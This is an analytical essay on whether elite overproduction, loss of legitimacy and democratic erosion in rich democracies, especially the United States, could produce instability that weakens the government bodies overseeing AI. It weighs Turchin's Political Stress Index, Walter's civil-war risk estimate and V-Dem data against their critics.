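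The sociologist Jack Goldstone first set out the theory in 1986 to explain the English Revolution of the 1640s. He then applied it to the French Revolution, the fall of China's Ming dynasty and the revolutions of 1848, among others, as he recalls in *A review essay on End Times* (2023). Peter Turchin, who began his career modelling animal populations, has extended it to ancient Rome, the American Civil War and the United States today. *End Times* (2023) is his book on the subject for general readers.

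*CRISES AVERTED* (Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical sequence. A society's economy stops expanding while its population keeps growing. Wages fall behind, and the owners of land and businesses keep more of what the economy produces. More people become rich, or study in the hope of joining the elite, and many of them want public office, but the number of senators, ministers and judges hardly changes. Some of those who miss out turn against the system, and Turchin calls them counter-elites. Meanwhile, rich families use their influence to keep taxes low, so the state can't pay for relief or keep order, and people lose faith in it. By then a riot, a famine or an assassination can set off a much larger conflict. Nobody can predict the trigger, but the theory holds that researchers can measure the pressure as it builds.

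Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, regard competition within the elite as the most important cause of instability. In their reading of history, better living standards do not restore calm until the surplus of elites has also shrunk. If they are right, a government could pay generous benefits to everyone who lost a job to AI and still face trouble from ambitious people who want a position more than an income.

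### The Political Stress Index

Turchin and Korotayev multiply the three pressures to get a single number, the Political Stress Index.

| Component | Formula | Source of the American figures |
|---|---|---|
| Popular hardship | (1 ÷ relative wage) × share of people living in cities × share of people in their twenties | Wage, GDP and census data |
| Elite competition | (1 ÷ relative elite income) × (number of elites ÷ number of government jobs) | Estimates derived mainly from wages |
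| State weakness | (national debt ÷ GDP) × share of people who distrust the government | Treasury data and Pew Research Center polls |

The relative wage is a worker's wage divided by GDP per head, so it falls whenever GDP per head grows faster than wages. Relative elite income is the same ratio for the elite. The model estimates the number of elites indirectly, by assuming that people rise into the elite faster when the relative wage is low. It then calculates elite income by dividing the surplus, which is whatever workers do not receive, among the elites. A larger elite therefore raises the index in two ways, because each member has more rivals for a government job and a smaller share of the surplus. If nothing else changes, 10% more elites raise this component by 21%, because 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21.

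Suppose mass layoffs raise popular hardship by 30%, and the resulting deficits and distrust raise state weakness by 30%, while elite competition stays constant. The index rises by 69%, because 1.3 × 1.3 × 1 = 1.69. A simple average of the three components would rise by only 20%.

Multiplying the pressures assumes that each one makes the others more dangerous. This is plausible, since a hungry crowd is a greater threat when ambitious politicians are ready to lead it. But multiplication also treats equal percentage changes as equally important, so a rise in debt from 100% to 130% of GDP counts as much as a rise in distrust from 50% to 65% of the public. A country with no national debt would score zero, however poor and angry its people were. The index is not a probability, so a score 69% higher does not mean that a revolution is 69% more likely.

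The formula would initially indicate less stress in the "jobless prosperity" that Andrew Hall fears, even as workers fell further behind everyone else. Suppose that AI doubled a country's GDP while wages, population and the national debt stayed the same. The relative wage would halve, which would double popular hardship, but the ratio of debt to GDP would also halve, and the two changes would cancel out. Elite competition would fall at first, because the elites would have more to share, and would rise only as more people joined them.

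### The forecast of 2010

In early 2010 *Nature* asked scientists for forecasts for the next decade. In *The Science behind My Forecast for 2020*, Turchin (2020) recalls that he already had a model of the United States and that its results scared him. He replied that the decade was likely to bring growing instability in the United States and western Europe. The forecast was bold because violent unrest in the large Western countries had been declining for 25 to 40 years.

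Turchin and Andrey Korotayev later checked the forecast against 1946 to 2018 data from a database of political events. They counted riots and peaceful anti-government demonstrations, each involving about 100 people or more. Both became roughly ten times as frequent in the United States after 2010, and Britain followed the same pattern. Unrest also rose sharply in France, Italy and Spain. Turchin and Korotayev left out Germany because reunification complicates the comparison. They finished the analysis in January 2020, before the pandemic and the protests over the killing of George Floyd.

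The forecast was correct, but how strongly it supports the theory depends on how likely unrest was to rise anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks the theory has a 50% chance of being true, and that unrest had a 90% chance of rising if the theory is true and a 60% chance if it is false. Seeing unrest rise should then increase their confidence in the theory to 60%. If that 60% chance of unrest were 30% instead, their confidence should increase to 75%.

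There are several reasons to think unrest was fairly likely to rise anyway. It was very low by 2010, so it had much more room to rise than to fall. The worst financial crisis in decades had just happened, and earlier crises of that kind had led to more protests. Governments across Europe were cutting spending, and social media was making protests easier to organise. Turchin had also identified a separate 50-year cycle of American violence that was due to peak around 2020, but he and Korotayev left it out of the model.

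The five countries also shared the same financial crisis, and their protesters copied one another, so they don't count as five independent tests. Researchers had built full models only for the United States and Britain, yet unrest followed a very similar course in all five. A better test would also check whether countries with a low index stayed calm. Finally, most of the increase was in peaceful demonstrations, which is weak evidence on whether frustrated elites bring down states. After 2010, the United States had five times as many peaceful demonstrations as riots, whereas in the late 1960s riots were more common.

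A more demanding test is under way in Japan. *Work on Structural-Demographic Theory*, an archive on Turchin's website, includes a 2025 paper in which he and Georg Orlandi forecast Japanese instability up to 2050. They plan to compare their theory with rival explanations and to check the forecasts after ten years, which will be too late to guide most decisions about AI.

### Turchin's argument about AI

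In a blog essay written in response to ChatGPT, Turchin argues that AI will undermine stability far more than earlier machines did because of whose work it threatens. He compares men without college degrees to horses, which had no power to resist when cars and tractors reduced their number in the United States from 21 million to 3 million between 1900 and 1960. In his account, the men had only slightly more power. Their wages stagnated from the late 1970s, and without leaders of their own they could do little except vote for populists.

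Graduates, by contrast, have the skills and connections to organise. Turchin says a surplus of highly educated young people has been the main force behind revolutions from 1848 to the Arab Spring of 2011. He worries most about recent law graduates. Robespierre, Lenin and Castro were lawyers, and in the United States a law degree is the surest route to political office for anyone who isn't very rich. The country had 1.5 lawyers for every 1,000 people in 1970 and 4 by 2010.

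New American lawyers also fall into two groups by starting salary. About a quarter of reported starting salaries are around $190,000 and about half are around $60,000, with almost none in between. Many of the lower-paid graduates owe $160,000 or more in student loans. Turchin cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44% of legal work, and he expects the result to be a breeding ground for radical groups. He gives a time frame of about a decade and says he hopes he is wrong.

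The argument goes further than the model behind the 2010 forecast, which estimates the size of the elite from workers' wages and so contains no figures for law degrees or unemployed graduates. If AI replaced half of the country's young lawyers but did not affect ordinary workers' wages, the model's elite component would not change. The forecast's success therefore provides no direct evidence about lawyers, and that part of the argument rests on historical examples.

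Timothy Heath, a researcher at the think tank RAND, applies the theory to human-level AI in *Could Artificial General Intelligence Adoption Start a Civil War in America?* (Small Wars Journal, 2025). He imagines displaced professionals turning against the leaders who backed the technology and winning followers among workers who have been losing ground since the 1970s. He also expects that democracies will be tempted to use their political institutions to suppress rival elites. This suppression matters more for AI oversight because it doesn't require a civil war. A government that treats lawyers, officials and academics as potential enemies will struggle to find independent people to inspect AI companies.

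### Whether America has a surplus elite

The political scientist Yascha Mounk thinks the premise is false, as he argues in *There Is No Surplus Elite in America*. He accepts that graduates who cannot get the positions they expected can destabilise a country, which Samuel Huntington had argued in 1968. In 1960 South Korea's law schools produced about eighteen times as many graduates as the profession could absorb, and student protests helped bring down the president that year. But American graduates are in a very different position. Mounk puts unemployment among recent graduates at around 5%, using figures from about 2024. Many start out in jobs that do not need a degree, but he says this was just as common three decades ago.

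Mounk concedes that far more people want to be professors, novelists or senators than ever will be, but argues that this has always been so. The ratio of new history doctorates to academic jobs, for example, was about as bad in the 1970s as today. He also argues that Americans who miss out on these careers can still find good work, perhaps as advertising executives or university administrators, and earn well above the median wage within five years.

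Mounk's objection is strong against Turchin's account of the past decade but weaker against his argument about AI. It depends on the fallback jobs, and AI may be able to do much of the work of an advertising executive or a university administrator. If those jobs disappeared, American graduates would be closer to the position of South Korean graduates in 1960.

So far the evidence is mixed. In early 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York put unemployment among recent graduates at 5.8%, the highest since 2021, and found that about 41% were in jobs that do not usually require a degree. Unemployment among older graduates is much lower, but most of them have established careers. The clearest sign of trouble is still the fall in employment among the youngest workers in AI-exposed occupations, though not all of these workers are graduates and the cause is disputed.

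The decline also began long before generative AI. In *The Great Reversal in the Demand for Skill and Cognitive Tasks*, Paul Beaudry, David Green and Benjamin Sand found that American demand for highly skilled work stopped growing around 2000, while the number of graduates kept rising. Graduates took less skilled jobs and pushed people without degrees into even less skilled ones. *Are Young College Graduates Losing Their Edge in the Job Market?* (2025), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that young graduates' advantage in finding work over people with only a high school diploma had been shrinking since about 2000.

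This history supports Turchin's older claim that the United States was producing too many graduates before AI arrived. But the graduate job market has also been getting worse for a quarter of a century without a revolution. AI would have to make the decline much steeper to have the effect he predicts.

Law graduates have seen no such collapse yet. According to the National Association for Law Placement, a record 93.4% of the class of 2024 had jobs about ten months after graduating. But large firms recruit students a year or two in advance, so that figure mostly reflects decisions made before today's AI models existed. It also includes jobs of every kind, even those, such as office manager, that may leave a law graduate feeling like a failure.

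Frustrated graduates can also work through ordinary politics. An essay in Turchin's archive credits Zohran Mamdani's victory in New York's 2025 mayoral election largely to young graduates who earn barely enough to live on. Turchin sees them as evidence for his theory, but their candidate won and took office under the existing rules.

### Who counts as elite

Turchin's critics also complain that he changes the meaning of "elite" to suit the case. Mounk quotes Francis Fukuyama's observation that the word sometimes covers the richest 1%, sometimes the richest 10% and sometimes everyone with a degree. According to a review of *End Times* in *Compact* magazine, Turchin first defines the American elite as the wealthiest tenth, then adds anyone with military, economic, bureaucratic or ideological power, a definition that could include an online influencer.

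Whether a country has overproduced elites depends on who counts as elite. If everyone who has been to college counts, the elite includes more than 100 million Americans, most of whom are doing well. If the term covers only members of Congress and people in similar positions, there have always been more aspirants than positions. A researcher who can choose between the two definitions after the event can find elite overproduction in almost any troubled country.

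*Crises Averted*, which Turchin co-wrote, offers a partial defence. Societies differ, so researchers have to measure the same pressure in different ways. Wages are a good guide to hardship in the United States, but few people in Qing China worked for wages, so access to farmland is a better guide there. This is reasonable as long as researchers choose the measure before they know the results. They can't do this for the great revolutions, because they already know which societies broke down.

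Compact also questions whether revolts are led by people whose ambitions have been blocked. Fidel Castro was a successful young lawyer from a rich family. Tucker Carlson, the American broadcaster whom Turchin discusses at length, is an heir to a frozen-food fortune and has had a brilliant career. Mounk adds that most of Donald Trump's new supporters are working-class voters, not disappointed academics. Mounk's point does little to weaken the theory, which expects the masses to come from outside the elite. Castro and Carlson are harder for it to explain. A defender could say that members of a crowded elite compete harder with each other, and that even the winners then look for new allies. But this makes the theory harder to test, since almost any leader would fit it.

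### A rival forecast

Zeng, Blank and Schroeder, in *Using AI to model future societal instability*, predict no political crisis in the United States. They model how ageing affects public finances. As the working-age share of the population falls, governments collect less tax and have to spend more on pensions and health care. They compare the United States, Sweden, India and China up to 2050, and expect a fiscal crisis only in China, where the working-age share falls by about 15 percentage points from its 2010 peak. They describe the United States as stable, partly because foreigners are so willing to lend to it, though they think it may struggle to find the political will to pay for pensions.

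Their forecast is only weak evidence against Turchin's. They extend the last three years of budget data in a straight line, leave education out of the model, and assume no large shock, which rules out a sudden transformation by AI. They use "instability" to mean gradual tensions or a major change of political direction, whereas Turchin means a breakdown of the state, so both forecasts could come true. They also asked the chatbot Claude to project the budgets, and its answer was broadly similar, but it used the same data.

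They do raise a good objection, drawn from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, that groups with high status and low pay, such as artists and teachers, have long existed without causing political breakdown. They also note that the share of Chinese people with higher education is rising steeply. If a surplus of graduates is as dangerous as Turchin believes, China should also be heading for serious trouble, unless its government represses the surplus graduates. Because China also develops very capable AI, a theory tested mainly on American data may leave out a large part of the problem.

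### Whether 75% of crises end in collapse

Heath writes that about 75% of past societies in this predicament suffered some sort of political collapse, such as civil war or revolution. Turchin's own claim is narrower. In a passage from *End Times* that Goldstone quotes, he writes that 75% of crises ended in revolutions, civil wars, or both. A revolution can replace a government without the state collapsing, as the French Revolution did.

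The figure comes from CrisisDB, a database of historical crises that Turchin and his colleagues are building. When he wrote the book, they had found patterns in roughly 100 of about 300 cases, according to a review on the website Human Journey. *What factors allow societies to survive a crisis?* (FJehn, 2024) summarises a draft paper based on a later version, which covers 168 crises. Around 50% of those crises involved a civil war, and only about 5% led to some kind of collapse. The 50% does not contradict Turchin, since revolutions without a civil war could account for the rest of his 75%. But if "collapse" means the end of a state or society, 75% is about fifteen times too high.

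Turchin and Korotayev admit that the earliest tests were partly circular, because Goldstone used the same history to build the theory and to test it. They reply that researchers have now studied at least twenty crises in detail, and that most of these studies came later and used new data. A deeper problem is that almost all of the societies studied had a crisis, so the studies cannot show how often societies under the same pressures avoided one.

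*Crises Averted* partly fills this gap by examining four societies that came under similar pressure but avoided the worst outcomes: the early Roman Republic, England in the early nineteenth century, Russia under Alexander II and the United States in the Progressive Era. In England, years of riots and protest led to a long series of reforms that gave more men the vote and protected workers. But all four societies had already seen violent unrest, so they do not show how often pressure builds without leading to unrest. According to the paper, the theory also does not predict what form a crisis will take or how severe it will be.

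Two papers that Turchin co-wrote describe the record in conflicting ways. *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* (Hoyer, Holder and colleagues, 2025) concluded from the 168 cases that the consequences of a crisis are largely unpredictable and that there is no typical crisis. Two months later, *Flattening the curve on societal crisis* (Hoyer, Francois and colleagues, 2026) said that these pressures, if left unchecked, had led to violent unrest, civil war and misery "in almost every instance". The words "left unchecked" may explain part of the difference, because they exclude societies that reformed in time. But if researchers use the absence of war as evidence that a society checked the pressures, the statement is true by definition.

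The first of these conclusions has more evidence behind it, and it makes the theory much less useful for estimating catastrophic risk. Oversight of AI could probably survive a decade of demonstrations but probably not a civil war, and we cannot use the theory to predict which to expect. The database also ends in the early twentieth century, so it contains few democracies and no modern welfare states. More worryingly, the median crisis lasted 22 years, so if Turchin is right that an American crisis began around 2020, it could easily still be going on when the critical window opens.

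## Loss of legitimacy and the chance of breakdown in rich democracies

Governments can survive angry workers and ambitious rivals as long as most people accept their right to govern. Political scientists call this acceptance legitimacy. People who see their government as legitimate will pay taxes they dislike, obey officials they did not vote for and accept losing an election. A government without legitimacy has to force or pay people to cooperate in these ways, and no government has enough force or money to do that with everyone.

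Suppose Westmark, the imaginary country whose governing coalition collapsed, has ten million taxpayers and enough staff to prosecute 20,000 tax cheats a year. If 1% of taxpayers cheat, each cheat has a one-in-five chance of prosecution. If 10% cheat, the chance falls to one in fifty. Cheating is then much safer, so more people will try it, even though the tax office has lost no staff. OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) makes the more general point that governments people trust find it easier to carry out reforms without relying on excessive enforcement.

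### How doubt spreads

A legitimacy crisis often starts when the losers of an election believe the winner cheated. They then have a reason to reject whatever the winner does in office, including appointments, instead of waiting for the next election as they could if they trusted the count.

This doubt then spreads to government agencies. Opponents of the government see its appointees as partisans, while a new government may see the officials it inherits as enemies and replace them. In the United States, the Supreme Court made replacing officials easier in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which struck down the legal protections against dismissal for heads of independent agencies. At least three-quarters of the political scientists surveyed for Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) consider the ruling a threat to democracy. If a president can dismiss regulators at will, the president's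 opponents have less reason to believe what regulators report.

People who object to a dismissal or a new rule go to court, so judges have to settle more political disputes. If the losing side blames its defeat on the judges' politics, it may stop obeying court rulings, and no other institution can settle the dispute.

Official data can lose its authority in the same way. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after a weak jobs report and claimed, without evidence, that the figures were rigged. If his supporters distrust the figures from before the dismissal and his opponents distrust the later ones, Americans will have no agreed count of jobs. This would matter most during an AI shock, when voters and politicians need to know how many jobs have been lost to AI.

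Many people seem to distrust their politicians but still accept the state that the politicians run. In the OECD's survey of 33 member countries, people trusted the police, the courts and the armed forces most, and trusted the civil service more than the national government.

### What trust surveys measure

In September 2025, 17% of Americans trusted the government in Washington to do what is right always or most of the time, compared with 73% in 1958 (Bell, *Public Trust in Government*, 2025). But trust had already fallen to about 25% by 1980, and it has not risen above 30% since 2007. The United States has therefore had low trust for much of the past half-century without breaking down.

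The answers also depend on who is president. Under Joe Biden in 2024, 35% of Democrats and 11% of Republicans trusted the government. By September 2025, with Trump back in office, 9% of Democrats and 26% of Republicans did. Much of this distrust is dislike of the party in power, and people can dislike a government while accepting its right to govern.

Measured trust also depends on how the question is worded. The OECD asks people to rate their trust from 0 to 10 and counts 6 or above as trust. By that measure, 40% of people in its member countries trust their national government and 43% have little or no trust, about the same as in 2023. The United States did not take part, but a spring 2026 survey that used the same question found that 27% of Americans trust theirs. According to the Partnership for Public Service's *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies*, that would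 place the country 31st of 39, level with Latvia and just ahead of Chile. That is a poor result, but neither Latvia nor Chile is close to collapse.

Confidence in elections is a better guide to legitimacy, because it affects whether losers will accept defeat. Before the 2026 midterms, 55% of Americans expected a fair and accurate election, down from 64% in 2022, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Bright Line Watch found that between early 2026 and July, confidence in the national vote count fell from 70% to 58% among Republicans and rose from 55% to 66% among Democrats. It suggests this may be partly because Democrats had become more likely to win back Congress. In July only 25% of Republicans thought that American elections were free of pervasive fraud, half the share in February 2025. These figures are worrying, but the gap between the parties was far smaller than after the 2020 election,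 when Republicans overwhelmingly believed that Democrats had stolen the presidency.

### Whether American democracy is in decline

Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America’s democracy* compares three organisations' ratings of how democratic countries are.

| Rating of the United States | 2015 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem Liberal Democracy Index (0 to 1) | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
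| Freedom House (0 to 100) | 90 | 84 | 81 |
| Economist Intelligence Unit (0 to 10) | 8.05 | 7.85 | 7.65 |

All three ratings fell in 2025, the V-Dem score by 24% and the other two by less than 4%. V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, has 25,464 yearly country scores going back to 1789, with a larger one-year fall in only 36 of them. The largest was in the Netherlands in 1940, the year of the German invasion. V-Dem's uncertainty range for the 2025 American score is 0.51 to 0.62, so even the top of the range is well below the score for 2024.

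The biggest declines were in limits on the executive, the rule of law and freedom of expression. One of the scores that fell most measures whether the legislature investigates illegal or unethical conduct by the executive. Election scores barely moved because V-Dem reassesses them only in election years, so it was still using its 2024 assessment. On this evidence, American voters could still remove their government, but other institutions had become much worse at checking it between elections.

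Most of V-Dem's data come from expert judgement, which may be biased. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2023) looked at objective indicators, such as how often governments win elections, and found little evidence that democracy had declined worldwide over the previous decade. One possible explanation for the difference between the two kinds of data is that experts who keep hearing about a global decline rate their own countries lower. Another is that leaders now weaken democracy in subtler ways that objective indicators miss.

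Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, tested the first explanation on 334 of V-Dem's experts. They asked half of them about democracy worldwide before asking about their own country, and the other half afterwards. If global pessimism drives the scores, the first group should have judged their own country more harshly. They judged it only slightly more harshly (0.31 against 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1), and the difference could easily be chance. Unexpectedly, being asked about the world first did make experts more pessimistic about their country's restaurants.

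This is reassuring about global gloom, but the more obvious worry in the American case is that experts' dislike of a particular president biases their ratings, which the experiment did not test. Bright Line Watch, which also surveys experts, adjusts some of their forecasts because they have been too pessimistic in the past. However, its experts have also raised their ratings of the country. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average rating fell from 67 in November 2024 to 53 in April 2025, then recovered to 60 by July 2026. The decline is probably real, since every measure based on expert judgement shows it, but its size is very uncertain.

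### A model of political breakdown

Democracy ratings do not measure how likely a country is to break down. The best-known attempt to forecast breakdown came from the Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded research group. Its paper *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates et al., 2010) identified 141 episodes of instability between 1955 and 2003, including civil wars, genocides, state collapses and sharp turns from democracy to authoritarian rule. The lead researcher, Jack Goldstone, also founded structural-demographic theory.

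Instability began in only 1.9% of the years that Goldstone and his colleagues studied, so they borrowed a method that medical researchers use for rare diseases, comparing each patient with similar people who stayed healthy. For each of the 117 outbreaks of instability with usable data, they compared the affected country with three countries from the same region that had remained stable, using data from two years before the outbreak.

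After testing a large number of possible causes, they kept four:

- the type of regime
- infant mortality, relative to the world average
- armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries
- state discrimination against a minority

With these four variables, the model correctly classified just over 80% of both the outbreaks and the stable cases. Regime type mattered most, and the danger was greatest in partial democracies with factionalism. A partial democracy chooses its leader in competitive elections, but the contest is somewhat unfair, or political participation is restricted or poorly established. Factionalism means polarised blocs pursue narrow interests and refuse to compromise. Thailand before its 2006 coup is one of the paper's examples.

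The odds of instability in these countries were about 37 times as high as in full autocracies and 14 times as high as in full democracies. The political scientist James Vreeland objected that the data on factionalism partly record low-level violence, so the model might be using violence to predict violence. When Goldstone and his colleagues added separate measures of protest and violence to the model, the effect of regime type hardly changed.

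Adding income, inequality, inflation, recession and public debt to the model's four variables did not improve its forecasts. This is evidence against a direct path from AI job losses to political breakdown. It also fits poorly with Turchin's Political Stress Index, which includes public debt. But an economic shock could still do harm indirectly by making politics more factional, and no country in the data lost much of its office work within a few years.

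A model with 80% accuracy can still give mostly false alarms. When the researchers tested the model on 1995 to 2004, using only the data available at the time, it placed 18 of the 21 outbreaks in the fifth of cases with the highest risk. But that fifth contained 251 cases, so only 7% of the warnings were followed by an outbreak. The model may also be less useful now, since *The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2020) found that its predictive power varied substantially over time.

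### The claim of a 4% yearly risk

Barbara Walter, a political scientist who joined the task force in 2017, brought its work to a wide audience with her book *How Civil Wars Start*. The two warning signs she emphasises are anocracy, a middle ground between democracy and autocracy, and political parties that form around race, religion or ethnicity instead of ideas. She told journalists in 2022 that countries with both have a 4% chance of civil war each year (National Press Foundation, *In A 21st-Century Civil War*, 2022).

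If the chance of civil war stays at 4% a year, a country has a 0.96¹⁰ = 0.66 chance of avoiding one for ten years, so the ten-year risk is about 34%. Walter added that the risk "goes up by 4%" every year that the two conditions last. This is roughly true of the total risk, but the risk in any single year does not grow.

Walter writes in Political Violence At Glance's *Is the US Headed Toward Civil War?* that she saw both warning signs appear in the United States at "a surprisingly rapid rate". The essay *The top X-factor EA neglects* presented 4% as the yearly risk for the United States. But the task force did not study the United States, and in October 2022 Walter thought the country was "not moving closer to civil war at this point".

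The classification of the United States as an anocracy rests mainly on the Polity Project, which rates countries from −10 to +10. Polity lowered the country's score from +10 in 2015 to +5 in 2020, the top of the anocracy range of −5 to +5. In January 2025 it placed the United States "at the cusp of autocracy", but Pew leaves Polity's ratings out of its charts because the project lacks steady funding and no longer updates them every year. Freedom House still rates the United States as free, and V-Dem calls it an electoral democracy.

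The category is also too broad. Goldstone and his colleagues abandoned it because very different governments can fall in the middle of the scale. Brookings' *Democracy and civil war* (2017) finds fairly clear evidence that strong democracies have fewer civil wars, but less conclusive evidence about the regimes in between.

The biggest problem is that most countries in Walter's comparison group are much poorer than the United States. In the task force's model, the odds of civil war were about four times as high in a country with high infant mortality (at the 75th percentile) as in one with low infant mortality (at the 25th). If the risk is 4% a year where infant mortality is high, it would be about 1% a year, or 9% over ten years, in an otherwise identical country where infant mortality is low. This is only a rough correction, because infant mortality partly stands in for poverty and weak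 government.

### The record of rich democracies

The task force's list of 141 episodes includes only three rich, long-standing democracies: France in 1958, the United Kingdom from 1971 to 1982, and Israel, whose conflict with the Palestinians is an unusual case.

France had gone through about twenty governments in twelve years under a weak parliamentary system when army officers in Algeria rebelled. Parliament handed power to Charles de Gaulle, who gave the country a new constitution with a stronger president. The old republic ended, but France remained a democracy. The British episode was the conflict in Northern Ireland, which counts as a civil war because the task force required only 1,000 deaths in total and at least 100 a year. London suspended Northern Ireland's parliament in 1972, but national elections continued and governments changed peacefully, so a British regulator could have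 kept doing its job throughout the 1970s.

If we count about twenty rich, long-standing democracies over the 49 years, two episodes give a yearly rate of about 0.2%.

| Comparison | Yearly chance | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Civil war in anocracies with identity-based parties (Walter) | 4% | 34% |
| The same, adjusted for low infant mortality | about 1% | about 9% |
| Any instability, all countries | 1.9% | 17% |
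| Any instability, rich and long-standing democracies | about 0.2% | about 2% |

Two episodes are too few for a precise estimate, and the true rate for rich democracies could be several times higher. The United States is also more polarised than most of those democracies were. A ten-year risk of civil war between 2% and 9% seems more reasonable than 34%, and most such conflicts would be more like the one in Northern Ireland than the American Civil War.

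Democracy itself has an even better record in rich countries. In *Modernization: Theories and Facts* (1997), Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi studied the years from 1950 to 1990 and found that no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. Democracies had spent a combined 736 years above that income, but even with no failures, the true rate of collapse could be as high as 0.4% a year, or 4% over ten years. The study also counts only outright collapse, so it could miss a decline like the one V-Dem reports.

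### Whether automation would remove the protection

Mass automation would make countries richer on average, but this may not make their democracies safer, because the protection wealth provides probably depends on who has the money as well as how much of it there is. Przeworski's explanation for why wealth protects democracy is that people in rich countries have too much to lose from a fight. A comfortable voter whose party loses an election keeps her job and her house, and can wait four years for another chance.

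If AI took a voter's job and she lived on a government payment, the next government could cut her income. Losing an election would hurt her far more than it does now, and so would having to wait for the next one. The owners of AI companies would also have more at stake, because an election could decide how heavily the government taxed them. Automation would also give governments less reason to keep workers content, because strikes would be less of a threat and governments would rely less on taxes from workers, who now provide much of their revenue.

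The oil monarchies of Kuwait and Qatar show that a country can be rich without being democratic when its income does not depend on its citizens' work. Neither country was a democracy when the oil money arrived, so oil did not end democracy there. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. This suggests that established institutions can survive a change in where a country's money comes from, at least if the government shares the money widely. However, Norway had decades to adapt, and its people kept their jobs.

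Rich democracies would probably be less safe after mass automation than the historical record suggests, but nobody can say by how much. Their protection against breakdown is also likely to weaken gradually, as savings run out and voters come to depend on the state. If the critical window opens early in the transition, rich countries may still have most of that protection.

### Paralysis and erosion

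Governments are much more likely to stop working properly than to collapse. The American federal government shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025 because Congress had not agreed on funding. This happened without anyone rejecting the constitution. An AI shock would give the parties more to fight about, such as benefits for displaced workers and taxes on AI companies.

Democratic erosion, in which elected leaders weaken the limits on their own power, is already under way. Staffan Lindberg of V-Dem accuses the Trump administration of "politicizing civil service and oversight bodies" and intimidating the judiciary, the University of Gothenburg reports. According to Bright Line Watch, forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus are tracking 37 possible signs of erosion for 2025 and 2026. Eleven had occurred by July 2026. The forecasters expect many of these to happen again in 2027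 and 2028, including mass pardons for the president's associates and orders against his critics. They thought it extremely unlikely that anyone would block certification of the midterm results over alleged fraud or foreign interference.

American democracy declined in 2025 while unemployment was below 5%, so AI job losses cannot explain the decline, and preventing them would not reverse it. If AI does cause an economic shock, it will hit a political system that has already lost some of its checks. Democratic erosion can be reversed. V-Dem counts 18 countries that are becoming more democratic, including Brazil and Poland. Bright Line Watch's experts expect the American rating to rise from 60 to 72 by 2032 if a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028, and to fall to 49 if a Republican endorsed by Trump wins.

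A civil war in a country with nuclear weapons and leading AI developers would be so dangerous that even a 2% chance justifies some preparation. But plans for AI oversight should give more weight to the risk that the legislature fails to pass a budget or the president dismisses the inspectors. Either could stop inspections even if the country is at peace and holds elections on time.

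## How instability weakens the bodies that oversee AI

An agency that oversees AI can fail without being abolished. Ministers may be too busy to act on its warnings. Its money may run out, its experts may resign, or a new government may put a loyalist in charge. Developers may share less information with it, and courts and legislatures may leave its powers unclear. These failures also happen in stable countries, so showing that instability weakens oversight requires evidence that it makes them more common or more severe.

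### Attention and money

Governments can deal with only a few subjects at a time, so bank failures or riots leave less room for AI. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg studied about 5,000 natural disasters from 1968 to 2002 and found that American relief depended on what else was in the news. A disaster during the Olympic Games needed three times as many casualties as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief, even though the Games don't affect how much help the victims need.

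Senior politicians decide on disaster relief, but specialists do most AI oversight and can keep testing while ministers are busy. Distraction does the most harm when specialists need a decision from senior politicians, for example to revise a rule or stop a release. The signs would be missed deadlines and unanswered warnings. An economic shock from AI, unlike the Olympics, would at least keep AI in the news. But politicians would mostly want to know about jobs, and a committee can spend a year on benefits for displaced programmers without discussing the risk from pathogens.

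Work can also pile up inside an agency. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues) describes a "congested bureaucracy", in which people use AI to write more comments and complaints than officials can read. The agency can fall behind even if every one is sincere. Unrest would add to the backlog by giving more people a reason to write.

An agency can run out of money because a government short of revenue cuts its budget, or because a divided legislature passes no budget at all. A small agency may be spared the cuts, since closing it would save so little, but it would still be exposed to a lapse in funding, which in the United States closes most offices within hours. The signs of a shortage would be postponed tests, cancelled contracts and unfilled posts. Other democracies have less disruptive rules. If the EU's budget is late, the European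 Commission can spend a twelfth of the previous year's budget each month, so a deadlock would keep the AI Office's funding at roughly last year's level.

### Staff and leadership

Whether officials leave after a change of government depends largely on how well the law protects their jobs. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) studied Brazilian towns, where mayors can replace many staff. It compared towns where the mayor's party had narrowly lost an election with towns where it had narrowly won, so whether the party changed was close to random. A change of party led to managers and ordinary staff being replaced across several services. Test scores in town-run schools fell by 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 47th or 48th. In the same towns, schools outside the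 mayor's control showed no such fall.

The American civil service used to be much steadier. *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, 2023) matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations and found that career officials, unlike political appointees, did not come and go with presidents. But when a president from the opposing party took office, the contracts that a procurement officer supervised tended to run later and further over budget. The records end before the mass dismissals of 2025, so they may overstate how secure American officials are now.

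An agency that tests AI has few experts to lose, and stopping recruitment can do as much damage as a purge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it employs 60 specialists and 15% of them leave each year. If it can't hire, 43 remain after two years, even though nobody left for political reasons. If upheaval also raises yearly departures to 35%, only 25 remain. An ordinary recession might instead help the agency by making secure government jobs more attractive. *Weak Markets, Strong Teachers* (Markus Nagler, Marc Piopiunik and Martin West, 2020) found that Florida teachers who entered the profession during recessions raised test scores more than others did. A recession would help an AI agency in this way only if it also reached the AI companies that compete for the same people.

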